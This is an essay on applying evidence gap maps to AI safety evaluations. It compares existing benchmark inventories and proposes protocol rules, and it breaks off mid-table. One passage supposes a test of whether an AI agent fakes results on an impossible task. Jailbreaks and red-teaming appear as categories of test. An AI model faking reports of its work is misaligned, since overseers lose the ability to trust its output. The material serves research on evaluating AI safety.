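# Evidence gap maps for AI safety evaluations: what the tests cover, how good they are, and what is missing

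## What is an evidence gap map, and what would one of AI safety evaluations show?

An evidence and gap map (EGM) is a table of the research on a broad topic. Its rows and columns divide the topic into parts, each cell holds the studies that fit both its row and its column, and an empty cell means the map-makers found none. Organisations in international development and social policy have made maps under this name since about 2010, mainly to show funders where research is plentiful and where it is missing. A similar map could cover AI safety evaluations, which produce evidence about whether an AI system can cause harm or tends to. Companies, universities and government institutes run these evaluations and publish them in different places, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which dangers have a test.

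### Tests and their results

A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can repeat it on another model and compare the results. For a simple safety benchmark, researchers write a few hundred requests that a chatbot should refuse, such as how to culture a dangerous virus or word a blackmail letter, then send them to the model and count how many it answers.

Other evaluations resemble laboratory experiments. To test whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, researchers can recruit people with no laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets through a set of harmless stand-in procedures. To test models that work alone on tasks with many steps, such as writing software or answering email, researchers can build a mock office, assign a job that can't be finished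 honestly, and watch whether the model reports the failure or fakes the result.

All of these involve an instrument, which is the test itself, and results, which come from running the test on a particular model. If the list has 400 forbidden requests and a model answers 12 of them, the list is the instrument and 3 per cent is a result. The next version of the model might answer 60, or none. People talking about AI easily confuse instruments with results. For example, "There is evidence on bioweapons risk" can mean that a test exists, or that somebody has run it on the model that a company is about to release.

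### Where gap maps come from

Saran and White (2018), in *Evidence and gap maps*, compared the methods of the organisations that make such maps. The earliest maps they found date from 2003, when a prevention research centre at Yale mapped research on complementary medicine, and a British group, the EPPI-Centre, did the same for a teaching method called personal development planning. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which specialises in studies of whether development programmes work, introduced the term "Evidence Gap Map" in 2010. Its first map covered the effects of agricultural programmes on health and nutrition. The format spread quickly, and a 2017 count reached 73 maps in international development alone.

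The Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews in social policy, began piloting its own evidence and gap maps in 2017. Its journal published the first two in 2020, according to the editorial *Evidence and gap maps* (Saran, 2020). One covered 396 studies of agroforestry, and the other covered 166 studies of programmes for people with disabilities in poorer countries.

The Campbell Collaboration's manual, *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020), illustrates the format with a map of research on homelessness. The rows list things that governments and charities do for homeless people, such as health services, addiction support and end-of-life care. The columns list the outcomes they hope to change, including health and housing stability. Bubbles in the cells represent studies, with bigger bubbles for more studies. Primary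 studies and systematic reviews have separate bubbles, and colour shows how much the map-makers trust them. Red, for example, marks reviews in which they have low confidence. Clicking a cell opens the list of studies, and filters can limit the map to, for instance, randomised trials or research from Asia. The row and column headings and the filters together make up the map's framework.

The bubbles don't show what the studies found. A large bubble where addiction support meets housing stability means that many researchers have studied whether addiction support keeps people housed, but they may have found that it doesn't. The standard term for this kind of map, "effectiveness map", doesn't make this clear, and White and colleagues themselves note that an effectiveness map does not show effectiveness. According to Saran and White, the people who commission maps often misunderstand this, and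 map-makers should explain it at the start.

Some evidence gap maps do summarise findings. *Enhancing Policy Impact Through Knowledge Translation* (Mohan and White, 2025) describes a map of 136 studies on the maltreatment of children in institutions, where clicking on a cell brings up a short summary of the findings. Mohan and White were also working on a map of 573 studies on preventing conflict and atrocities, with an average effect size for each cell and more than 250 cells to summarise. Averaging results like this would be awkward for AI evaluations even with unlimited labour, because the average of an old model's score and a new model's score doesn't describe any system that people use.

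### Maps, systematic reviews and scoping reviews

A systematic review finds every study on a narrow question, such as whether and by how much addiction support helps homeless people stay housed, and combines the results. An evidence gap map covers a much wider field but records far less about each study. It works well as a first step towards a review, because a funder can see from a crowded cell that there may be enough studies for one.

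Scoping reviews are harder to tell apart from maps, because they are also broad and often report no combined finding. *Mapping reviews, scoping reviews, and evidence and gap maps (EGMs)* (Campbell, Tricco and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two by how their categories are chosen. A mapping team normally fixes its framework beforehand and plots the studies against it, while a scoping review team can develop its categories as it reads, which suits an open question such as how researchers use a certain term.

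Campbell and colleagues think that having a framework matters most for finding gaps. Without one, reviewers have to infer what is missing, and a team planning its next project may well identify a gap that suits the study it already wants to propose. They also say that no other kind of review finds gaps as rigorously. That may be right, but Howard White of the Campbell manual is a co-author, and much of the praise for gap maps comes from people who make them. Campbell and colleagues do concede that a fixed grid leaves less room for exploration than a scoping review does, which is a serious drawback in a field like AI, where new kinds of harm keep appearing.

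The boundaries are also less firm than these definitions suggest. Li, Ghogomu and colleagues (2025), in *Key concepts and reporting recommendations for mapping reviews*, reviewed 68 documents on how to map research and found 24 different terms and 55 definitions. *Prioritising methodological research questions for scoping reviews, mapping reviews*, a plan for an expert survey, says that definitions of gap maps "are not well established". *Mapping Evidence on Care Interventions for People Living With Motor Neurone Disease*, a 2026 protocol, reports that there is no agreed standard for reporting a gap map either, although two are in preparation. Anyone who applies the method to AI will therefore be using one that is still unfinished. However, computing already has a related method, the "systematic mapping study" used in software engineering, which four of the documents that Li and colleagues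 collected discuss.

### How a team makes one

The team first decides which kind of evidence the map will cover and checks that nobody has already made it. Campbell teams define the scope with PICOS, a formula from medicine that stands for population, intervention, comparison, outcome and study design. For the homelessness map, the population is people in rich countries who are homeless or at risk of it, and the interventions are the services in the rows.

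Next, the team develops the framework, which White and colleagues call the most important and often the most difficult part of the job. Team members look for an accepted classification, consult funders and practitioners, try out the headings on some studies and write a dictionary that defines every label. The choice of headings largely determines what will later look like a gap.

Before the main search, the team writes a protocol that sets out the scope, framework, search strategy, coding form and plan of analysis. Saran and White include a published protocol in their definition of a map. If the rules are public before anyone knows what the search will find, the team cannot quietly change them to fill or create gaps as it prefers.

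The team searches several databases and records the exact search terms. It also extracts the studies included in the systematic reviews it finds, a step called unzipping, and checks research registries for studies still under way. A search for AI evaluations would need to cover more kinds of sources, because some evaluations appear only in a company's own documents.

Screening takes the most time. Two people check the search results against the inclusion rules. White and colleagues say a systematic review usually has 2,000 to 5,000 records to screen, and a map 15,000 to 30,000, sometimes more. They allow four to six weeks of full-time work for this, even with machine learning, though it takes longer in practice. Li and colleagues started with 28,886 records for their survey, which was a scoping review rather than a map but followed much the same procedure. After removing 11,746 duplicates,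 they kept only 68 of the remaining 17,140, about one in 250.

A team member then codes every study that passes by filling in a form that assigns the study to its cells and filters. The manual recommends a trial run on 20 to 30 studies, because coders who read a label differently will put the same study in different places. Coding one study takes less effort than in a systematic review because nobody has to extract the findings, but there are more studies to code.

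Evidence gap maps differ in whether they include critical appraisal, the judgement of how far each study deserves trust. White and colleagues recommend it but don't require it. Saran and White found that 3ie appraises systematic reviews but not primary studies, citing a lack of time. Campbell and colleagues describe mapping as an approach that does not include appraisal. Skipping it would be a mistake in a map of AI tests, because a careless test would add as much to the size of a bubble as a careful one. Whether medicine's risk-of-bias tools would work for AI tests is a separate question.

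Finally, the team publishes the interactive map with a written report that describes how the studies are distributed. White and colleagues suggest putting the total number of studies in the map's title, because one study can appear in several cells and readers who add up the bubbles will count it more than once. Separate papers from one project also inflate the count. For example, *Chez Soi*, a Canadian experiment that gave homeless people housing in five cities, accounts for around 20 entries in the homelessness map.

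Campbell estimates that making a map takes one or two senior researchers and two junior ones 6 to 12 months, though three months is possible. Li and colleagues found time estimates in 13 guidance documents. Five were for one to six months, five were for six to twelve months, and three were for more than a year. AI companies can release several new models in that time.

Mohan and White say that a map usually serves some further purpose. Their example is the map for the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity that works to keep young people out of crime. It held over 2,000 studies, including more than 200 systematic reviews, and the Campbell team used it to find the reviews behind an online guide to 17 approaches. In Uganda, a map brought together over 500 evaluations of development programmes, many of which had gone unused because officials did not know they existed. It is plausible that AI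 evaluations are overlooked in the same way.

### What an AI map would plot

Most evidence gap maps list interventions in the rows and the outcomes they are meant to change in the columns. Safety tests don't fit this format because they measure a system rather than try to change it. A list of forbidden requests, for example, is neither an intervention nor an outcome. Some AI research does fit, such as a study of whether a filter reduces the number of dangerous answers.

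People at 3ie have argued that the term "evidence gap map" should cover only studies of effects and reviews of such studies. On that view, a table of AI tests would need another name. But in the Campbell manual, White and colleagues allow maps of any body of research and mention several that have no interventions in the rows, including maps of how common a problem is and maps of risk factors. *Systematic mapping of threats to U.S. beef production* maps hazards to an industry. The nearest precedent is probably a map Saran mentions of the tools, methods and metrics that researchers use to study the links between farming and nutrition. Like an inventory of AI tests, it catalogues ways of measuring.

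People have discussed gap maps for AI safety online, though in the older format. A mock-up from that discussion is a table of thirteen policies that might alter the pace of AI progress, from taxation and subsidies to sanctions and treaties, set against data, algorithms and computing power. Letters in the cells grade the certainty of the evidence, but they are placeholders that aren't based on a literature search. The table also covers policies, not evaluations. One reader replied that they doubted the field agrees on which outcomes it wants.

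A map of evaluations could put risks in the rows and test methods in the columns. Each number in the small grid below is an invented count of different tests.

| Risk (invented example) | Fixed question set | Simulated task for an AI agent | Trial with human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making a biological weapon | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheating on an assigned task | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Emotional dependence among users | 3 | 1 | 0 |

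The fullest cell, for question sets on biological weapons, contains a 9 because nine such sets met the map's inclusion rules. The number doesn't show how well current models do on them, whether the questions resemble anything an attacker would ask, or whether some of the sets take questions from others. The numbers in the grid add up to 23, but if four tests each combine two methods, and so appear twice, there are only 19 tests.

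The empty cell at the bottom right means that the search found no eligible trial in which people used a chatbot for some time and researchers measured how dependent they became. It doesn't show whether chatbots are harmless in this respect, and a company may have run such a trial and kept it private. In medicine, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* treated empty cells as absolute gaps in the evidence, but it was produced alongside a continuously updated review of the same subject, which a mapper of AI tests would seldom have.

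A map's numbers depend on whether it counts instruments or results. Suppose researchers have run each of the nine question sets on twenty models, while the one trial with human participants tested a single model. Counting instruments gives nine question sets and one trial, but counting results gives 180 from question sets and one from the trial. The trial is then easy to overlook, though it may be the more informative evidence. Question sets are easier to repeat than trials, so counting results will tend to give more weight to tests that are easy to repeat.

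Counting results makes other columns possible. A map with models across the top would show which models people have tested for which dangers, which would suit a regulator assessing a particular model. A map with settings across the top, such as tests before release or observation of real use, would show how much of the evidence comes from artificial conditions. A funder deciding which test to pay for next would get more from the columns in the grid above. White and colleagues encourage teams to display the same studies under different headings, and an AI team could do this too if its coding form records the test, the model and the setting in separate fields from the start.

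## What do the existing inventories of AI safety evaluations report, and how were they built?

Several teams have listed the AI safety evaluations they could find. Four of these inventories cover many kinds of harm, and each has roughly 140 to 210 entries. In the two that include language counts, most tests are only in English. Two of the four differ on whether researchers produced more or fewer new safety tests in 2024 than in 2023.

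### What the inventories found

The oldest inventory comes from Google DeepMind. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, and read the technical documents that companies release with their models. They also looked for later papers that cited the evaluations they had found, and invited submissions through an online form. Besides benchmarks, they counted studies of how people interact with an AI system, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

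Rauh and colleagues describe three gaps. The first is in the kind of output tested. Nearly all the evaluations tested text, four tested audio and none tested video. The second is in the kind of harm. Few evaluations dealt with malicious use, threats to people's autonomy, or social and environmental damage. Unfair representation and toxic language had the most evaluations, at 95, but 23 per cent of those measured only whether a model associates particular jobs with men or women. The third gap is in context, because most evaluations examined a model's output in isolation. In an earlier account of the project, Google DeepMind (2023) reported that 85.6 per cent of evaluations did this, 9.1 per cent studied people using a system, and 5.3 per cent studied wider effects on society.

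These figures are now three years old and best read as history. The zero for video is also partly due to the inclusion rules. Rauh and colleagues counted an evaluation only if somebody had already run it on a generative AI system. They mention in a footnote that tests for harmful video existed but nobody had used them on such systems, so an inventory of available tests would have had entries for video.

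SafetyPrompts started in January 2024 as a website that lists open datasets for testing or improving the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 102 of these datasets, and the 2025 conference version covers 144. Its scope is narrower than DeepMind's. It includes only text datasets that deal explicitly with safety and are available on GitHub or Hugging Face, two websites where programmers share code and data. It excludes tests of images, code-writing models, general ability and plain factual accuracy.

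The authors already knew 44 of the 144 datasets. They advertised the website on Twitter and Reddit, and other people suggested 51 more. Then they searched the papers behind those 95 datasets for references to others, and did the same with each new find. This technique, known as snowballing, produced the last 49.

Of the 144 datasets, 113 are only in English and ten are only in Chinese. Most (112) are for evaluation, and only six consist of good conversations for a model to learn from. Röttger and colleagues found very few datasets of natural conversations between people and chatbots. About half of the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers themselves, who may not write like ordinary users. A growing number contain jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Röttger and colleagues point out that jailbreaks may resemble what a sophisticated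 attacker does, but are little help in assessing the risks to a vulnerable person who means no harm.

The other two inventories date from 2026. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 benchmarks using the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management grid that classifies dangers by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them.

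Most of the benchmarks (170) test known knowns, which are recognised dangers with familiar triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 test known unknowns, for example by using software that keeps rewriting its attacks to find new ways of causing a recognised failure. Five test unknown knowns, which are problems that specialists elsewhere have documented but safety testers tend to overlook, such as models doing worse on data unlike their training data. Only two test for unknown unknowns, which are dangers that nobody has predicted. One uses tests written by a language model, and the other involves several models interacting.

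Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks score models mainly or entirely by the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, so in most of the others a mildly offensive reply can count as much as a dangerous one. Most (143) test a single exchange, although people often talk to a chatbot for much longer.

Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, lists 195 benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. Of these, 165 are only in English and 170 are solely for evaluation. Solanke classes seven as popular, meaning that the field treats them as standard or cites them heavily. Solanke mainly argues that researchers have plenty of benchmarks but no common way of measuring, since papers use terms like "safety score" to mean different things, and that many benchmarks have not been maintained.

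The shares of English-only tests in SafetyPrompts (78 per cent) and AISafetyBenchExplorer (85 per cent) are close enough to be believable, but they may still be too high. Röttger and colleagues accepted datasets in any language, but they relied on suggestions from their own research community and on references in papers they already had. They could easily have missed a Chinese safety test that its makers described only in Chinese. The other two teams would certainly have missed it, because Rauh and colleagues searched only for publications in English and Yu and colleagues kept only papers in English.

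### How the inventories compare with a gap map

None of the four teams set out to make an evidence gap map, but all four draw conclusions about what is missing, and those conclusions depend on the same precautions that a map does. The table below shows which of six such precautions each paper reports. "None reported" means that the paper describes no such step, though the team may have taken it.

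| Precaution | Rauh and colleagues | Röttger and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Solanke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol fixed in advance | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Documented search | Partly: names databases and types of search term | Partly: gives a count for each step, but nobody could repeat the appeal for suggestions | Yes: gives the exact query and the places searched | None reported |
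| Two people screen each item | None reported | Yes | None reported for screening; a second author checked the coding | None reported |
| Figure for agreement between coders | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Quality appraisal | No, and the paper warns readers of this | No, because usefulness depends on the purpose | Partly: codes features such as scoring and severity, without an overall rating | No: rates complexity, not quality |
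| Update plan | Public form for additions, no schedule | Promises continuous updates, no schedule | None reported | Numbered versions, no schedule |

SafetyPrompts has the best screening. Two authors reviewed each candidate, and the project's files list the rejected datasets with the reasons, so outsiders can challenge individual decisions. Yu and colleagues give the best account of their search. AISafetyBenchExplorer is the hardest to assess, because Solanke explains in detail what the catalogue records about each benchmark but not how the 195 benchmarks were selected.

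The missing agreement figures matter most for the Rumsfeld matrix, because reasonable people will sometimes disagree about whether a benchmark looks for a known unknown or an unknown unknown. Two authors practised on ten items and discussed their differences, and the team then revised its rules. For the full set, one author coded each benchmark and another checked it. That procedure is sensible, but readers can't tell from it how often two people working separately would have chosen the same category. If another team moved three borderline benchmarks into the group of unknown unknowns, that group would grow from two to five. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as "indicative trends rather than precise measurements".

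Published search counts also help readers catch mistakes. In the first version of SafetyPrompts, Röttger and colleagues reported finding 77 datasets in their first steps and 35 more through snowballing, for a total of 102, but these counts add up to 112. The error is probably harmless, and the counts in the later version (44, 51 and 49) do add up to its total of 144.

### Stopping when nothing new turns up

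Yu and colleagues coded benchmarks in batches until they reached saturation, the point where new material no longer adds new ideas, rather than coding every benchmark that matched their criteria. This method is common in interview studies. After 160 benchmarks, they found no new patterns in further batches of 10 to 15, and they continued to 210 to make sure.

This works well for their main purpose of identifying the common weaknesses of safety benchmarks. It also supports their larger percentages reasonably well. If the 210 benchmarks were a random sample, the 79 per cent that rely on pass/fail scores would have a margin of error of about five or six points, and a true figure of 74 per cent would lead to the same conclusion about the field.

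The last 50 benchmarks could easily have added nothing new even if a rare type of test had yet to be found. If a type makes up a share *p* of all existing benchmarks, the chance that *n* benchmarks picked at random include none of that type is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a share of 2 per cent and 50 benchmarks, that chance is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. A type has to make up about 6 per cent of all benchmarks to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing among 50.

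The whole sample of 210 gives a more precise estimate, but it still can't establish that a type of test doesn't exist. A type that never appears in the sample could make up as much as 1.4 per cent of the field. If there were 1,000 eligible benchmarks, that would be 14 of them, so a funder could pay for a supposed first benchmark of a type that already exists. Two of the 210 benchmarks cover unknown unknowns, which, again assuming random sampling, is compatible with a share of about 0.1 to 3.4 per cent of the field.

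The sample may also not be random. Yu and colleagues don't explain how they decided which benchmarks to code first. If they started with well-known conferences and left preprints for later, or took papers in the order the search returned them, the benchmarks they never reached could differ from the ones they coded.

A team making a gap map would have to code every paper that passes screening, because an empty cell is evidence of a gap only if the team checked every candidate. This needn't take much longer, because the team could record two or three details per paper, such as the type of harm and the method, instead of the many that Yu and colleagues recorded for each benchmark. It could then study a sample in depth and stop at saturation.

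### Whether keyword search can work

Röttger and colleagues rejected the standard method, a keyword search of large databases, because combinations such as "language model", "safety" and "dataset" return thousands of results on Google Scholar but still miss many relevant datasets. A paper about toxic conversations or social bias, for example, may not contain the word "safety".

The first reason is weak by the standards of gap maps, whose makers often screen tens of thousands of records. A small team could screen a few thousand, though even that is tedious and the team may well have better uses for its time.

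The project's own list confirms the second reason. *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025), a copy of the website from April 2025, gives the titles of the papers behind 149 datasets. Only 42 of the titles contain the word "safety", and none of the 35 in the bias category does. Abstracts would contain the word more often, but a search that depended on it would clearly miss many of the papers.

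Adding synonyms is the usual remedy, and it makes a keyword search of this literature workable. Of the 35 bias titles, 28 contain some form of "bias" or "fairness", so adding those two terms finds most of the category from titles alone. Yu and colleagues similarly searched for any of about a dozen terms, including "fairness", "privacy", "ethics" and "red teaming". They searched the titles and abstracts of preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and of papers from the main conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics.

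Their query has its own flaw, though, because it also requires the word "benchmark". That word appears in some form in only 28 of the 149 titles on the SafetyPrompts website, although including abstracts would raise the number. People who run open-ended red-teaming exercises or trials with human participants have little reason to call them benchmarks. Yet these methods are the most likely to reveal a danger that nobody expected, because it is hard to write a fixed set of tasks for a problem that nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues found 170 benchmarks for known knowns and two for unknown unknowns, and some of that imbalance therefore results from searching only for benchmarks. It may be a fair criticism of benchmarks, but it isn't good evidence that safety researchers in general neglect unexpected dangers.

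The SafetyPrompts method has advantages too. Only two of its 144 datasets appeared in journals, while 28 had only a preprint and four only a blog post, so asking the people who make such datasets is a good way to find them. Publishing the list early also let others use it a year before the final paper came out.

The method gives no assurance that the list is complete. The team's own knowledge and the public appeal together produced 95 datasets, and snowballing then increased the total by half. This suggests that experts in the field, even with many people helping, were unaware of a large part of it. Snowballing also misses some datasets, because it follows references backwards in time and can't find a dataset that no paper on the list has cited, as is often the case with very new ones. Rauh and colleagues partly avoided this by searching forwards for papers that cite the ones they had. They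 also combined keywords, company documents and public submissions, and a map of AI evaluations could use all of these. None of the four teams tried to estimate how much its search had missed.

### Whether the number of new tests peaked in 2023

Röttger and colleagues count 43 new datasets in 2023 and 59 in 2024, and they expected 2025 to set another record. Solanke counts 57 new benchmarks in 2023, followed by an 18 per cent fall in 2024, to about 47, and a steeper fall in 2025. Solanke suggests that the field is moving from producing benchmarks to refining them. Someone deciding whether to pay for new tests would draw opposite conclusions from the two papers.

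The wider scope of Solanke's catalogue doesn't easily explain why its count is higher than SafetyPrompts' in 2023 but lower in 2024. The catalogue includes tests that SafetyPrompts would exclude, such as a general-knowledge quiz, a test of financial reasoning and a test of finding security flaws in blockchain programs. A wider scope should raise the count every year, so it could explain the difference only if the extra tests were concentrated in 2023. Of these three examples, the quiz dates from 2024 and the other two from 2026.

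Another possibility is that the two lists count different things. SafetyPrompts counts datasets, and one paper can introduce several. For example, one paper by Bianchi and colleagues on making models safer through extra training accounts for six of the datasets dated 2024. However, counting papers instead of datasets on the April 2025 website reduces the 2023 total from 41 to 34 and the 2024 total from 63 to 56, so there is still a rise from 2023 to 2024, and it is proportionally a little larger.

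Late indexing is a more plausible explanation. New tests take time to attract citations and reach the people who compile lists, so the most recent year in any inventory tends to look too small. Solanke's catalogue dates from early 2026, so its steep fall in 2025 may be partly due to late indexing. But late indexing doesn't explain why Solanke's count for 2024 is lower than Röttger and colleagues' count. They stopped collecting on 17 December 2024, so late indexing should have reduced their count for that year more than Solanke's.

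SafetyPrompts has three dated versions, which show how its numbers changed. The last column is a tally of the dates on the website.

| Year of dataset | Version to March 2024 | Version to December 2024 | Website, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 or earlier | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2021 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| 2022 | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| 2023 | 47 | 43 | 41 |
| 2024 | 15 (two months) | 59 | 63 |
| 2025 | – | – | 3 |
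| Total | 102 | 144 | 149 |

Late indexing should raise the count for a past year as people find datasets they had missed. The counts for 2021 and 2022 did rise slightly, but the count for 2023 fell twice. Some datasets must have been removed from that year or given a later date.

Röttger and colleagues certainly changed some dates. The first version cites XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, as a 2023 work. The website lists it under June 2024, when it was presented at a conference. Three other datasets, SimpleSafetyTests, GlobalOpinionQA and GEST, moved from 2023 to 2024 in the same way. These four would account for the whole drop from 47 to 43 if nothing else changed. This is slightly odd, because for their cut-off they define publication as when a dataset became available online, but they seem to have used conference dates for the yearly counts.

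In a growing field this pushes a lot of work into the following year. RuLES, a test of whether models follow simple rules, is dated March 2024 on the website, but its preprint is from November 2023. Ten datasets dated February 2024, including the six by Bianchi and colleagues, come from papers at the 2024 ICLR conference. Those papers were due in September 2023, and ICLR makes submissions public during review. Together with the four above, that makes 15 datasets that probably belong in 2023. The 2023 total also needs some correction in the other direction, because four of its datasets come from one paper that Rauh and colleagues cite as a 2022 work.

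These changes turn 43 and 59 into 54 and 44, so SafetyPrompts also peaks in 2023 and then falls by 19 per cent, close to Solanke's 18. The correction is rough because it assumes that the data came out with the papers and covers only the datasets whose earlier dates are easy to establish. A complete check could move the numbers further in either direction, but this one is enough to show that the rise in 2024 depends on which date one uses.

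It is less clear which date Solanke uses. The bibliography of AISafetyBenchExplorer dates RuLES to 2023 but XSTest to 2024, although both had preprints in 2023. If the catalogue itself mostly uses preprint dates, much of the disagreement disappears.

The trend also depends on whether datasets that reuse older content count as new. Röttger and colleagues date 59 datasets to 2024, and 34 of these take some or all of their content from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. The number made entirely from new material fell by about a quarter, from 33 in 2023 to 25 in 2024, even with the original dates. Röttger and colleagues see the reuse as a sign that the field is maturing, which is similar to Solanke's interpretation.

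Both lists are public, so anyone could settle most of this by looking up each of the 59 datasets in Solanke's catalogue. If a dataset appears there under 2023, the two lists date it differently. If it is absent, either it breaks Solanke's rules or the search missed it. These two explanations would be difficult to tell apart, since Solanke doesn't state clear rules for inclusion. Shared names are a smaller problem. For example, the "SafetyPrompts" in Solanke's tables is an unrelated Chinese dataset from 2023.

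## What should an inclusion protocol settle before anyone starts counting?

It would be easier to compare Röttger and colleagues with Solanke if both had stated in advance which date to use for a test and whether a test made from old questions counts as new. A team making an evidence gap map writes such rules into a protocol before it searches. The rules matter most where there are few tests. Suppose a search finds four tests of emotional dependence, all of which use software that imitates a lonely user. If the team decides after seeing them that only tests with real people count, the cell drops from four to zero, and the team can report a striking gap. The rule is defensible, but readers can't tell whether the team chose it on its merits or to create the gap.

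### Writing and registering the rules

A Campbell team first files a title registration form, where it describes roughly what kinds of study the map will cover, and then writes a protocol with the exact rules. Registering a protocol means depositing a dated copy with an outside body, such as the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans. The team can still change its plan, but readers can compare what it planned with what it did.

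*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, shows why it is useful to register a minimum agreement score in advance. Two people separately recorded which model each paper mainly tested. Their agreement score was 0.681, below the registered minimum of 0.80. They scored 0.896 on whether a paper named any model at all, but that measure wasn't in the registered plan, and the calculation made agreement almost automatic. Without the plan, a less candid team could have published only the higher score.

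Registration offers less protection here than in a clinical trial, where researchers write the plan before anyone has seen results. People who map AI tests already know many of them. Röttger and colleagues began with 44 datasets they knew, and White and colleagues strongly recommend piloting the search, the screening form and the coding form before submitting a protocol. A team can partly address this by attaching a list of the evaluations it knew when it wrote the rules.

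A protocol can be short. Campbell, Wong and colleagues (2024) published one in *Methods used in the development, production and updating of evidence* for a survey of how people make gap maps. It has four questions, three inclusion rules and a list of 19 items to record about each map. One rule admits only maps made with the program EPPI Mapper. The researchers explained this choice and acknowledged it as a limitation before collecting any data.

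### Translating PICOS

Campbell teams define a map's scope with PICOS, but White and colleagues allow variations for maps that don't study the effects of programmes. An AI team can therefore adapt it. The table shows one adaptation for two of the tests described at the start: a list of forbidden requests, and a trial in which amateurs try a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure.

| PICOS | AI version | List of forbidden requests | Trial with amateurs |
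|---|---|---|---|
| Population | System | Any chatbot | One chatbot, with its safety filters off |
| Intervention | Hazard | Help with making a biological weapon | Help with making a biological weapon |
| Comparison | Baseline | None | Amateurs with only a search engine |
| Outcome | Measured behaviour | Share of requests the chatbot answers | Number of steps people complete |
| Study design | Test design | Fixed question set | Randomised trial |

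The translation is loosest in the second row, because a hazard isn't something researchers give to a system. The trial would fit the medical version better, with amateurs as the population and access to the chatbot as the intervention. But then it would be classified under a different scheme from the question set, and readers couldn't see both kinds of evidence on one hazard side by side.

Coders should record the baseline, but an evaluation shouldn't need one to be included. Many question sets only report a score, so requiring a comparison group would exclude most of them. The system and hazard rows do need firm limits, because two reasonable definitions can produce very different lists. Röttger and colleagues cover only text models, while Yu and colleagues count any benchmark designed to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

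### Which evaluations are eligible

Capability tests are probably the hardest case. A test of whether a model can break into computers measures a skill that is itself dangerous. Yu and colleagues' rule depends on what a benchmark was designed for, so it could exclude a hacking test whose makers only wanted to measure progress. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) catalogued 635 AI benchmarks and had a language model sort them by subject from their names alone. They told it to use the "safety" label only for tests that explicitly deal with harm avoidance, toxic language or red teaming. People who checked the results then added the label to four cybersecurity tests.

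A map that leaves out capability tests will make it seem that few people are checking for dangerous skills, but one that includes them all will fill up with mathematics and programming tests, since almost any skill could help an attacker. A workable rule is to include a capability test when its task, such as finding a security flaw, is itself a step towards a listed hazard, and to mark these tests so that users can filter them out.

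Red-teaming exercises are difficult to compare because the attackers improvise. Excluding them would remove much of the evidence on unexpected failures, but including every mention would let a company get a place on the map just by writing that experts had "red-teamed" its model. The protocol can require a report to state which system people attacked, what they were trying to make it do and how they judged success. It should also specify how to classify an exercise that produces a reusable dataset. AnthropicRedTeam, for example, is a collection of attacks that developers later used as a fixed test for three model releases. The exercise and the dataset belong in different columns, with a link between them.

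Human-uplift trials measure how much more people achieve with a model than without it. SafetyPrompts excludes them because it requires a dataset that anyone can download. A map with the same rule would show no trials, even if researchers had run many. Including them adds little work, since they are expensive and therefore rare. The protocol must include them whatever their result, because a trial in which the model gave no help is also evidence about the hazard.

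Some evaluations appear only in a system card, the document that a company publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Sixteen came with safety results, and 11 of those relied at least partly on undisclosed company data. For three of them, Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3, all the safety results came from such data. A map without system cards would therefore miss much of the testing that companies do before release. But the descriptions in system cards are short and outsiders can't check them, and coders may count the same internal test again each time a new model comes out. Coders should give a recurring test one entry unless the company says it has changed.

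The protocol should also settle whether to include tests whose questions are private, even when a published paper describes them in detail. Developers may keep questions secret so that the answers stay out of models' training data, or because the questions could help an attacker. Excluding private tests would therefore tend to create false gaps around the most dangerous subjects. Including them could mislead a funder looking for a test to run. The simplest solution is to include them and record whether outsiders can download the test, request access or only read about it.

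Reviews differ on whether to include preprints. *Fairness or Fallacy?* (2026), a mapping study of AI bias in disease detection, excludes anything without peer review. *From Task Executors to Research Partners* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks for biomedical research, accepts preprints and other informal publications if they document the method, state how they measure performance and give adequate sources or technical detail. Requiring peer review would remove 32 of the 144 datasets in SafetyPrompts (22 per cent), because they have only a preprint or blog post. Coverage of new hazards would suffer most, since papers on them may still be in review. For a map of AI tests, the conditions in *From Task Executors to Research Partners* are better, and blog posts that meet them should count too.

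The protocol has to distinguish the language of a report from the language of the test it describes. A map restricted to English reports can include Chinese tests described in English papers, but like the existing inventories, it will miss tests reported only in Chinese. Reuel and colleagues excluded one Chinese paper from a literature review because they couldn't read the original, and they acknowledge that their registered plan had no rule for excluding papers on that basis. A team without Chinese readers can at least search in Chinese and publish the number of reports it had to exclude.

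### What counts as one evaluation

TrustLLM, a safety benchmark, combines 11 existing datasets. A map could count it as one evaluation, as 11, or as 12 if it lists both the benchmark and each dataset. Reuel and colleagues deal with this by arranging tests in a five-level hierarchy. The table applies this hierarchy to an invented suite of tests that measure whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, and to one trial with human participants.

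| Level | Meaning | Refusal suite | Human trial |
|---|---|---|---|
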